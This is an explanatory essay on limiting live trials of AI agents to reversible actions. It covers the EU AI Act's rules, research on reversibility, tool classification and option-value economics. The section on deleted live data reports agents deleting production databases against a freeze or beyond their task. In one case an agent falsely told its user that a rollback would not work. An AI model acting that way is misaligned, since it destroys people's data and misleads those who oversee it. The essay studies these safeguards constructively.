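# Reversibility as a precondition for testing AI systems in live settings

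## Trials limited to reversible actions and the question they raise

An AI agent is a system that completes a task by taking a series of actions through software tools, such as sending messages or changing records. Organisations usually test an agent before letting it act alone, and the tests eventually have to move into a live setting, with real people, records and money. In a reversible trial, the agent's actions take effect in that setting, but the testers allow only actions that they can undo. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a rule of this kind. But many agents will later have permission to do things that nobody can undo, and it isn't obvious how much a trial without those actions can reveal about such agents.

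An imaginary online shop receives 10,000 customer requests a month. About 9,000 need only an answer, 800 end in a refund, 150 in the closing of an account, and 50 in the deletion of all of a customer's data. The owner has an agent that can do all four jobs. Staff can reopen an account that the agent closed by mistake, and they can usually recover a mistaken refund, but they cannot recover deleted data once the last backup is gone. Answers are harder to classify because a customer may already have acted on a wrong one, so reversibility is a matter of degree.

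The owner could run the agent for a month with the deletion tool off, pass the 50 deletion requests to staff, and then review the record. This is a middle course between switching on all four powers tomorrow and leaving everything to the staff. The trial would cover 9,950 of the 10,000 requests. If the record is good, the owner will be tempted to switch the deletion tool on.

### Kinds of test, from least to most exposed

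The shop has other ways to test the agent. They differ in who sees the agent's output and what happens as a result.

| Kind of test | Who sees the outputs | What takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Testers | Nothing outside the test, which uses invented customers, orders and records |
| Isolated copy | Testers | Changes to a copy of the shop's real systems, which no customer can reach |
| Shadow mode | The team that studies the recordings, and nobody who deals with the customer | Nothing; staff handle each request as before |
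| Reversible trial | Customers, and staff who check the logs | Answers, refunds and account closures; the deletion tool is off |
| Live use with approval gates | Customers, and the member of staff at each gate | Any action, but a gated one only after a person consents |
| Unrestricted use | Customers, and staff only if they go looking | Any action, immediately |

In a simulation, testers script the customers, so they can include as many deletion requests as they like and every trick they can think of, but the agent encounters only the situations they thought of. An isolated copy adds the shop's real messy records, such as duplicate accounts and half-finished orders, but it does not update as the shop does, and no customers reply.

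Shadow mode is the first kind of trial to use live inputs. The agent receives each request as it arrives and proposes an action. The system records the proposal, and a staff member who never sees it deals with the customer. Hospitals call this a silent trial and have run enough of them to leave a useful record. Testing an agent this way is more complicated than testing a system that reads X-rays, because the agent's later steps can depend on replies to its earlier ones. If the agent's first move is to ask the customer for an order number, nobody sends the question, so no reply comes, and what the agent would have done at the third or fourth step stays unknown. Its next input is the conversation that the staff member had instead.

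In a reversible trial, the agent's actions change what it has to deal with next. For example, a wrongful closure produces an angry email, which the agent then has to answer.

An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person's consent before it acts. The table ranks gated use above the reversible trial because of the worst thing that can happen. If the person approves a wrongful deletion, the data are gone. In daily running, however, the gated agent may well have less freedom. A shop that gates refunds, closures and deletions requires a person to approve each one, while the reversible trial lets the agent close accounts on its own. The owner can also combine the two approaches, for instance by keeping the deletion tool off and gating closures.

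### Valid evidence

In such a trial, valid evidence means results that support the claim drawn from them about how the system will behave and perform in its intended use. Under this definition, nobody can judge whether a trial is valid without knowing the claim.

Suppose the shop's reversible trial produces 100 mistakes in 9,950 requests, or about 1%. If next month's customers resemble this month's, the agent should err about once in a hundred requests when it answers customers, refunds them and closes accounts. The trial included no deletions, so it doesn't show whether the agent would be about as accurate at those, which the owner may also want to claim. The shop gets 600 deletion requests a year. If the agent gets 1% of them wrong, it will wrongly delete six customers' data in a year, and if it gets 10% wrong, it will wrongly delete sixty customers' data. The trial results would be the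 same in both cases.

The reversible trial did not test whether an agent that checks carefully before closing an account will also check carefully before deleting one. The owner can reply that it probably will, because the same model does all four jobs. That may be right, but it is still an assumption about the agent.

The AI Act's definitions suggest a similar standard. In AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an archive copy of the law as first enacted, Article 3(57) defines testing in real-world conditions as the temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose", outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather "reliable and robust data" and check that the system conforms to the Act. Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider (the company that develops and supplies the system) specifies. Article 3(18) defines performance as the ability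 to achieve that purpose. So if a provider sells an agent as one that deletes customer data on request, deletion is part of its intended purpose, and a trial with the deletion tool off covers only part of what Article 3(57) describes.

### "Reversed and disregarded"

The clearest legal version of the limit is Article 60(4)(k) of the AI Act. Article 60 governs real-world tests of "high-risk" systems outside a regulatory sandbox, which is a controlled programme supervised by a public authority. The high-risk category includes uses such as law enforcement, border control and critical infrastructure. A provider may run such a test only if it meets eleven conditions. The last, point (k), as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, is that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". A shop's customer-service agent would probably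 fall outside the high-risk category, so the owner would not have to comply. The wording is still relevant to the owner because it combines two different safeguards.

Staff can reverse an agent's output after it takes effect, or disregard the output before it has any effect. Reversible trials rely on reversal as their safeguard. For example, the agent closes an account, the customer complains, and a member of staff reopens it. This works only if someone can restore the earlier state. Staff disregard an output when the agent recommends closing the account and they read the recommendation but do nothing. If they disregard every output by design, the trial is close to shadow mode. Disregarding an output requires a person and a pause between the output and its effect. An agent that carries out its own decisions through tools may leave no such pause.

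Earlier drafts did not require both. The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate legislation, used the words "reversed or disregarded" in point (k) of its own version of the article, part of its negotiating position of December 2022. A compromise text of October 2023 changed "or" to "and", and the Council's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) shows the two wordings side by side. That note lists the safeguards that the Council's presidency had added to win the European Parliament's agreement, including prior approval by an authority and a shorter maximum duration, but it does not list the change to point (k) or explain it.

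Whether the condition is "reversed or disregarded" or "reversed and disregarded" could decide a trial like the shop's. If a member of staff must approve each deletion, they can disregard any recommendation to delete, so the trial would satisfy "reversed or disregarded". But nobody can reverse a deletion once it is approved, so a strict reading of "reversed and disregarded" rules the trial out. A provider might answer that the deletion is then the staff member's decision and not the system's. The Act does not define "reversed" or "disregarded" in a way that would settle the matter.

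The wording also fits agents awkwardly. Article 3(1) lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of what an AI system produces. Point (k) repeats all of these except content. It is therefore unclear whether the provider must be able to reverse a misleading message to a customer, and nine-tenths of the shop's requests end in only a message.

The rule is meant to protect the people in the trial. *Recital 141* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, justifies the conditions by "the possible consequences of such testing on individuals". It lists the ability to reverse and disregard the system's outputs among the additional safeguards, alongside the protection and deletion of personal data. It does not address whether a test under these conditions yields good data.

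### The conditions around the rule

Other conditions besides point (k) also provide protection, and some of them affect the evidence too. The provider must draw up a testing plan and submit it to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale. By definition the plan describes the test's objectives, methodology, population and duration, so it is the natural place to state the claim the trial should support. The authority must approve the plan, but if it does not respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law does not provide for tacit consent. Suitably qualified people must oversee the test. The test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more, so it will miss a harm that takes fourteen months to surface.

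Participants must give informed consent, except in law-enforcement tests that asking for consent would make impossible. Those tests must meet a stricter condition on harm, which is that neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people in it. Requiring consent is plainly right for the participants, but it can make the results less valid, because customers who agree to let an AI agent handle their accounts may differ from those who refuse, and the agent will later serve both.

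Article 61 sets out what participants must be told before they consent. Article 61(1)(d), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the current Act, requires the provider to explain the arrangements for requesting "the reversal or the disregarding" of the system's outputs. Including both remedies makes sense for participants, since the one they need depends on when they ask. Under this provision, reversal depends on someone being there to receive the request, and often on a participant first noticing that something has gone wrong.

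Withdrawal is a limited remedy because, under Article 60(5), it does not affect what the testers have already done. Participants may leave at any time without giving a reason and may demand the deletion of their personal data. Article 60(9) makes the provider liable for damage that nobody reverses, but compensation may not restore what the participant lost. Article 60(7) also requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths, so the drafters evidently accepted that a reversible output could have irreversible consequences.

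A provider cannot avoid these requirements by calling the trial research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If the shop's agent were a high-risk system, its simulation and its isolated copy could therefore stay outside the Act, but its reversible trial could not. Shadow mode on live requests probably falls within the Act too, because Article 3(57) defines real-world testing by where it takes place, regardless of whether anyone acts on the outputs. A shadow-mode study would easily satisfy point (k), since there is nothing to reverse.

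Under Article 3(57), a real-world test counts as "putting into service" unless the provider fulfils all the conditions. A provider who left an irreversible tool switched on would therefore risk having to treat the trial as a launch.

Providers who want to go further can apply to a regulatory sandbox. Under Article 58(4), the authority and the participants agree on the safeguards for each real-world test in the sandbox, and that paragraph has no fixed equivalent of point (k). Article 59 is stricter for certain public-interest projects that reuse personal data from other sources. The provider must keep those data in an isolated environment, and the processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. These rules combine the table's isolated copy with the central safeguard of shadow mode.

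### The July 2026 amendment

Article 60 became applicable on 2 August 2026, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. Legislators had already amended the article through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which dates from 8 July and came into force on 27 July.

Article 60 had covered only the systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. It now also covers AI in products that fall under Section A of Annex I, a list of product-safety laws that includes those on medical devices. Point (k) is unchanged, so a company that wants to try a high-risk diagnostic system on patients under Article 60 must make sure that someone can reverse and disregard its outputs. The company must also obey any other law that governs tests of medical devices. In recital 26, the legislators say they extended the article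 "to foster innovation", "subject to sufficient safeguards".

Vehicles, aircraft and the other products in Section B of Annex I got a separate Article 60a. The same regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 60a covers machinery too. Each member state can decide whether to allow real-world tests under this article. A state that wants to allow them must adopt a framework and notify the European Commission before putting it into practice. The framework must include a testing plan agreed between the provider and the responsible authority, and it must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also apply some of Article 60's rules, including points (d) to (j) of paragraph 4.

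That leaves out points (a), (b), (c) and (k). Points (a) and (b), on the plan and its approval, have a counterpart in the agreed plan, but point (c), on registering the test in an EU database, and point (k) do not. A member state could write a reversibility condition into its own framework, and the general duty of protection might lead it to do so, but Article 60a does not expressly require it.

The legislators gave no reason for the omission in the official text. Recitals 23, 26 and 27 explain why they extended real-world testing, but none mentions point (k). Recital 27 adds that tests of Section B products should help to establish whether the systems meet the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. The earlier papers do not explain the omission either. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*, the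 Commission originally planned voluntary written agreements between itself and interested states. The cover note to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) reports provisional agreement on a revised Article 60a, again without mentioning reversal.

One trace of the rule remains because Article 60a imports point (i), which requires informed consent in accordance with Article 61, including an explanation of how to request a reversal. A carmaker may therefore have to tell participants how to request the reversal of outputs, even though Article 60a does not require anyone to be able to reverse them. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

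The main requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Providers have until then to find out whether their systems comply, and real-world testing is one way to do so. For Annex III uses and Section A products, any such test outside a sandbox must satisfy point (k).

Under the Act, real-world testing is meant to gather reliable data about a system in its intended use, while point (k) is meant to protect the people in the test. Anyone who adopts the same limit voluntarily, including the shop owner, has to consider both aims. How well the limit protects people depends on whether staff can undo what the agent did, in time and for everyone affected. The limit may also prevent the trial from answering the question that prompted it. The owner wanted to know whether to switch on the deletion tool, but the record of 9,950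 requests contains no deletions.

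## What makes an action reversible

The shop's owner turned off only the tool whose effects staff could not undo, which assumes that the meaning of "undo" is clear. Reopening a wrongly closed account puts everything right if staff spot the mistake the same day. Staff can still reopen it three weeks later, but that does little for a customer whose birthday present has already failed to arrive.

An action is reversible if a particular person or program can return a particular part of the world to its earlier state, within a stated time and budget, before anyone else has seen the change or acted on it. The claim "closing an account is reversible" is incomplete because it doesn't specify these terms, and each of them can change whether the claim is true.

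Reopening a closed customer account restores the customer's name, address and order history, but not the order that the closure cancelled. Whether the closure was reversible depends on which of these the shop's owner needs restored. The phrase "earlier state" is also ambiguous. It could mean what the database held just before the action, or what it would hold now if the agent had done nothing. In a shop that takes orders all day, these will differ within minutes.

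Whether an action is reversible also depends on who tries to undo it, when, and how much work it takes. A database administrator may be able to recover a record that the agent, front-line staff and the customer cannot. Many recovery tools have a deadline. Replit, which hosts software and sells a coding agent, gives customers on one paid plan seven days of history for a live database, according to its help page *Data recovery*. Customers who notice a mistake on the eighth day can no longer use that history to undo it. The work also grows with the number of actions. A staff member might reopen one account in five minutes, but if an agent closes 3,000 accounts overnight, reopening them all would take 250 hours.

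Finally, other people may have seen the change. If the agent posts a customer's address on a public review page, staff can take the post down in a minute, but whoever read it still knows the address.

### Restoration, compensation, stopping and severity

Restoration returns the affected state to exactly what it was before the action. Compensation leaves the effect in place and makes up for it, for example by giving a voucher to a customer whose present never arrived. The customer may be content with this, and the shop may reasonably prefer it. But counting vouchers as reversals in a trial record will make the agent's mistakes look more recoverable than they were.

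Stopping an agent prevents further mistakes but does not undo those it has already made. A badly timed stop can even add a problem. For example, stopping the agent partway through a refund can leave the order without a record of money that has already left the shop's bank account.

Reversibility is also different from low severity, though people confuse the two. Deleting a customer's preference for large print on invoices may be permanent, but hardly anyone would mind. If the shop sold medicines, closing an account the day before an insulin delivery could be very serious, even if staff could reopen it quickly. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) make the same distinction in *Can You Undo It?*, noting that an action that someone can compensate for may still do serious harm before the compensation arrives. They therefore don't offer reversibility as a substitute for judging severity or deciding who may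 authorise an action.

### The older version: reachable states

Reinforcement learning researchers defined reversibility mathematically before language-model agents existed. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A robot that learns this way has to attempt a task many times, and someone has to reset the scene between attempts.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained simulated robots to do that job themselves. Their system learned two policies, a policy being a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The forward policy attempted the task, and the reset policy tried to get back to the start. Before each forward action, the system estimated how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the reset earns a reward of 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, this estimate is simply the probability that the reset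 will succeed. The system allowed action a in state s only if

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min,

where Q_reset is the estimate and Q_min is a threshold that the designer chooses. Otherwise the reset policy took over. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of resets that needed outside help by 78%, and the program did not need more steps to solve the task.

The number describes a particular reset policy, so it already specifies who would do the reversing. A poor reset policy will rate a harmless state as inescapable, and early in training it can miss a state that really is. The method also assumes that the program can return from at least one of the states in which it has fully completed its task. Deleting a customer's data on request breaks this assumption, because the task is complete only when the data can't be recovered.

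Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes long journeys count for less. With γ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever getting to y. An obvious penalty for an action is then 1 − R, with y as the state to which the program ought to be able to return.

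This penalty cannot tell a small disaster from a large one. A robot that breaks one vase can never return to the state with every vase whole, so it pays the maximum of 1, and a robot that breaks a hundred vases pays the same. Krakovna and colleagues proposed averaging over all possible states instead:

penalty = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline for comparison, and the sum runs over every state x in the set S. The penalty is the average loss of access to possible states. Suppose there are a hundred vases, each whole or broken, and γ = 1. Breaking one vase makes half of all arrangements unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking ten gives about 0.999. The penalty for breaking one vase is now clearly smaller than for breaking a hundred, but the penalty for breaking ten is almost the same as for a hundred,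 unless the designer gives some states more weight than others.

The baseline used to measure a program's effects can give the program bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a simple sushi restaurant in which a customer eats the dish at the end of a conveyor belt. A program that compares the world with its starting state has an incentive to take the sushi away, because eating it is irreversible. Comparing the world with what would have happened had the program done nothing removes that incentive, but it gives a program rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt an incentive to put the vase back afterwards, because the vase would have broken had the program done nothing. They solved this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, and following both branches forward to catch delayed effects.

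A cook has to break eggs to make an omelette, so a flat ban on irreversible acts would rule out the task. A penalty for irreversible acts can still allow it if the reward for the omelette is large enough, which means that someone has to decide how large the penalty should be relative to the reward.

These older experiments ran on grids small enough for a computer to work through, whereas nobody can list every possible state of a shop. But the baseline problem remains in the systems people use today.

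### Five classes for agents' tools

Waghmare and Sufi, of Two Much Labs in Singapore, replaced the probabilities with labels. They label each tool call before the agent makes it, assuming the call will work as intended. The label depends on the "principal", the actor whose existing powers the recovery would rely on.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy | A likely example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
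| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | The principal can put the recorded earlier state back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Editing a private note after saving the old text |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | A refund that the shop can claim back for a small fee |
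| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Closing an account that only staff can reopen |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or compensate for it | Never act alone | Deleting data that has no backup |

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, either in a version history or a copy made before the action. The principal must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A shop that keeps a full log of every account closure meets the first requirement, but it may still be unable to reopen an account.

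Under the scheme, deliberately sending content to an outsider is R4 even if the sender can later delete the stored copy, and a company that adopts the scheme may not lower that class. This rule doesn't cover a notification that merely accompanies some other change. On a plain reading, the shop's 9,000 answers are therefore R4. Its 50 deletions are also R4, the 150 closures are R3, and the 800 refunds are R2 at best. None of the 10,000 requests ends in an R0 or R1 action, so the owner's "reversible trial" would contain almost nothing restorable under these classes. The owner could fairly reply that most wrong answers do little damage and that a second message corrects them, but should say openly that this argument rests on severity and compensation rather than reversibility.

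Waghmare and Sufi applied the labels to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are labelled R4, or "irreversible". These labels are draft judgements, made with AI help, about what the tools could do. They do not measure how often agents cause permanent harm.

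The labels are tentative. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The match rate doesn't measure accuracy, because the review was not independent. For 139 of the tools, an AI system proposed the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches. The sample included all 31 tools labeled R1, and Sufi left only one of them there, moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who would have to repair it. Anyone planning a trial limited to restorable actions will face the same questions.

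The labels also have to do better than a simpler rule. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs to see where a gate built on their five classes would pause for approval. In 456 ordinary retail conversations, it would have paused 776 times, or 1.7 times per conversation. A two-class rule that pauses whenever the agent is about to change something would have paused just as often in every conversation, so the five classes did not reduce interruptions in these retail recordings.

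### Scoring the way back

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, began with a different problem, a user who changes their mind while the agent is halfway through a job. They sort actions into four kinds. "Idempotent" actions, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable ones have a remedy that is acceptable under the user's new instructions, and irreversible ones have no remedy at a bearable cost. The scheme descends from the "saga", a database technique of the 1980s that pairs the steps of a long transaction with steps that make up for them. (The name "idempotent" is unfortunate. It normally describes an action that has the same effect twice as once, and deleting a record fits that too.)

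Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would put the same email in R4. Each choice suits its purpose. A user who has changed the time of a party mostly needs the guests to get the right time, but a company worried about leaks needs to know that a correction can't undo one.

Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible. The shop's agent has four tools, and only account closure has anything like an exact inverse, so its ratio is 1/4. Adding six tools that look things up would raise the ratio to 7/10 without making the agent any less dangerous. The ratio doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool or what is at stake. It also excludes elapsed time, which they treat as a sunk cost. That is sensible when an agent is deciding how far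 to roll back, but it means the ratio doesn't reflect the three weeks the customer spent without an account.

An AI agent with a better model may make fewer mistakes, but it still cannot unsend an email or take back a settled payment. To make the agent's actions easier to reverse, the system's owner has to change its tools, for example by having the deletion tool hold data for a month before erasing it.

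*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the search for an inverse to decide whether an agent's tool call can go ahead. A person first writes down, for each tool, which other tool would reverse it and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a call, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores each step from 0 to 1. The score for an exact inverse is that person's confidence in it. An inverse that works only under some condition, such as a time limit, gets the same score if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a compensating step is the confidence multiplied by (1 − loss), where the loss represents something like a cancellation fee. Using something up for good and causing an effect outside the system both score 0.

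The weakest step sets the score of the whole sequence, and the gate blocks anything below 0.80. A step with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.2 scores 0.76, so the call fails. Taking the minimum handles many doubtful steps less well than it handles one fatal step. Ten steps at 0.9 still score 0.9, but if each step independently had a 0.9 chance of working, all ten would work only about 35% of the time.

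Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with six models in each. The average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. In retail it fell for five of the six models. The gate blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations there because the written rules listed them as outside effects. Customers routinely ask for these, so the reversibility test forbade actions that the tasks required.

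There is little evidence that the search itself helps. In one airline test, Kang and colleagues removed most of the relations between tools, which made the gate block nearly every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Blocking many changes may therefore explain the whole gain. Task reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. The gate never runs the undo sequence it finds, so its score reflects what someone wrote down beforehand about recovery.

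### Trying the undo

Far fewer people have studied whether recovery works. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and found much more on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it. Waghmare and Sufi ran some recovery experiments, all on small artificial examples, and their results give reason to worry about relying on an undo button.

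In the first experiment, an agent's tool changed a text file, and in some runs a second writer then edited the file too. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text every time, but it also erased any edits the second writer had made. A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's change and kept the second writer's when they were in separate paragraphs. When both changes were on the same line, it left the file as it was for a person to resolve.

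This is the baseline problem again. The "earlier state" should mean the file as it would be now if the agent had not edited it. The first method fully restores the file as it stood before the agent touched it, but a colleague loses an afternoon's work. Reaching the better baseline can take judgement, so restoring a backup may not be enough.

The same thing happened in SQLite, a small database program, when the tool created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database's original content exactly, but destroyed the row. Even without a second user, deleting a table with automatic numbering left an empty internal table behind, so the undo was incomplete. Zhai and colleagues give creating and deleting a file as a model pair of exact inverses, but the two are exact inverses only if nobody else has put anything in the file.

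In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, the documented undo worked for an ordinary commit, which is a saved set of changes. When the agent had committed in the middle of merging two versions, the undo restored the files but lost the markers of the unfinished merge. When a colleague had made a later commit, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the tip of the branch and left the agent's in place.

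Whether closing a browser tab is reversible depends on the browser and the type of text field. In the tested versions, reopening a closed tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. A single label such as "close tab: hard to recover" therefore overstates the difficulty in some cases and understates it in others.

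Waghmare and Sufi chose these tests to probe particular claims, and the second writer always waited for the first to finish, so the experiments can't show how often recovery fails in real companies. They do show that a command called "undo" is weak evidence that an action can be reversed until someone has tried the command in the state where it will be needed.

### When agents deleted live data

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze that should have prevented any change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand. The loss was reversible, but it could have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent and given up. Replit's chief executive promised to separate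 development databases from live ones automatically and to improve the rollback. However, a rollback also reverts later edits and database changes, according to a description of the feature quoted by The Stack.

In one incident in April 2026, people misjudged in both directions whether data could be recovered. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies, kept its database with a hosting company called Railway. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent working in a test environment hit a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data. Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The most recent copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

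More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. The deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. PocketOS had trusted its backups too much before the accident and was too pessimistic about recovery afterwards.

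Abdelwahab also reports that whether the deletion could be reversed depended on how it was requested. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent sent its command directly to the company's programming interface, which had no such grace period. Railway has since added one, the kind of tool change that Zhai and colleagues recommend.

Restoring the database on Monday did not undo all the effects of the deletion. On the Saturday after the deletion, people had arrived to collect rental cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Those companies, which were Crane's customers, had spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

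Sometimes deleted data cannot be recovered. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian news report from July, describes an agent that mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. The PocketOS agent had likewise guessed that its deletion would affect only the test environment, according to the explanation Crane quotes.

### Hard cases

Suppose the agent sends one customer's order details to another, and the shop's staff delete the message ten minutes later. Deleting it restores the mailbox, but undoes the disclosure only if the second customer hasn't read the message. Nobody knows whether that will happen when the agent sends it, so anyone classifying actions in advance has to either assume the message will be read or gamble that it won't.

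A mistaken payment can be reversible for a shop but only partly reversible for its customer. Suppose the agent sends a €400 refund to the wrong person. Staff notice, recover the money, and pay the right customer ten days late. Because money is interchangeable, the shop's books balance again. But the customer was counting on the €400 for the rent, missed the payment, and now has a €30 late fee and a warning from the landlord. The shop can compensate the customer for the fee if it hears about it, but it can't withdraw the landlord's warning, which won't appear in its own records.

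The definition works least well when each action can be reversed but their combined effect cannot. If the agent wrongly closes 15 accounts a month and staff reopen each one within the hour, with every order intact, there will be 90 successful reversals over six months. But some of those customers will have stopped trusting the shop and told their friends why, and reopening accounts won't undo that. The gate in *POLAR* would not detect this cumulative harm because it scores one proposed call at a time. The owner would have to treat all the closures as a single action or limit the number of reversals allowed during the trial.

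These cases lead to a broader objection, that nothing is ever fully reversible. Time has passed, somebody has spent effort on the repair, and even a harmless look-up may leave a line in a log. If reversing an action means returning the whole world to its previous state, then no action in a live trial is reversible, and a rule allowing only reversible actions would rule out all of them.

The objection is correct that no one can restore the whole world to an earlier state, but reversing an action doesn't require that. People call two lengths of timber equal without measuring the atoms, because they know what the timber is for and how much error the job allows. Whether an action is reversible likewise depends on the purpose of reversing it and how much difference is acceptable. When Waghmare and Sufi tested Git and SQLite, they decided in advance which parts of the state a restoration had to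 match to count as exact, and they left out details such as timestamps and the physical layout of the database file. The shop's owner could set a similar standard for account closures, requiring staff to reopen the account within 24 hours and before any delivery has failed, with all orders and credit intact, and no more than five times a month.

Whoever chooses those numbers also decides whose losses count. In the R2 class, the principal must accept the leftover difference. In the shop, that means the business or its agent, and the customer with the late fee has no say. The EU rule requires that testers can "effectively" reverse an output, but it doesn't state how close the result must be to the original state. An owner who sets the tolerance before the trial can at least find out that the agent exceeded it. An owner who waits until complaints arrive will be tempted to set the tolerance to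 match whatever the staff managed to repair.

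## The option-value argument for keeping choices open

An owner who has decided which of the agent's actions are reversible still needs a reason to withhold the rest. The obvious reason is that a wrongful deletion does harm, but the owner could weigh that expected harm against the expected gain and switch the tool on today if the gain were larger. Two economics papers, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974), showed that this comparison omits the value of keeping the choice open when one option is permanent and better information is on the way.

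Both papers were about land. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) later used the geysers of Yellowstone National Park, which could be kept as a spectacle or tapped for geothermal power. If the United States keeps the geysers for visitors and comes to regret it, Congress can repeal the law protecting them and let power companies in. If the companies come first, they will eventually draw off so much hot water that the geysers stop permanently.

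Often nobody knows what the land is worth. Fisher and Krutilla describe a wild relative of corn that botanists found in a remote part of Mexico that developers had plans for. The wild plant is a perennial, unlike ordinary corn, which farmers have to sow every year. Successfully crossing the two might save American farmers about $4 billion a year, though Fisher and Krutilla call this figure highly conjectural. Anyone who had cleared the mountainside a few years earlier could have destroyed the plant without knowing it was there.

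Cost-benefit analysts commonly replaced each uncertain future benefit with its average and picked the option with the larger total. Fisher (1997) admits to doing this too in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A government that leaves land undeveloped can decide again later, when it may know what grows there. The method ignores this, because it treats the government as if it had to settle the land's whole future today.

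The argument for waiting has four premises. The value of the land must be uncertain. Development must be permanent, while preservation keeps both choices open. Waiting must not cost too much. Finally, information about the land's value must arrive before the second decision, whichever choice the government makes first. If only development can supply that information, the conclusion may change. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can reduce the uncertainty.

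### The two-period model

The economist Michael Hanemann later put the argument into simpler notation. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) applies this notation to a tract of land over two periods, now and later. The variable d₁ is 1 if the government develops the land in the first period and 0 if it doesn't, and d₂ is the same for the second period. Development is permanent, so land developed in the first period stays developed in the second.

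B₁(d₁) is the first-period benefit, which the government knows. B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ) is the second-period benefit, which also depends on an unknown fact θ, such as whether a useful plant grows on the land. E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability.

If nobody will learn θ in time, developing now and holding back are worth, respectively,

V∗(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

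The second line contains a maximum because a government that holds back can still develop later. Without news, though, it has to choose whichever looks better on average. If θ will become known at the start of the second period, holding back is worth

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

Now the government chooses after learning the facts, so the maximum is taken inside the average. Developing at once is worth the same as before, V̂(1) = V∗(1), because a government that has already committed itself can't use the new information.

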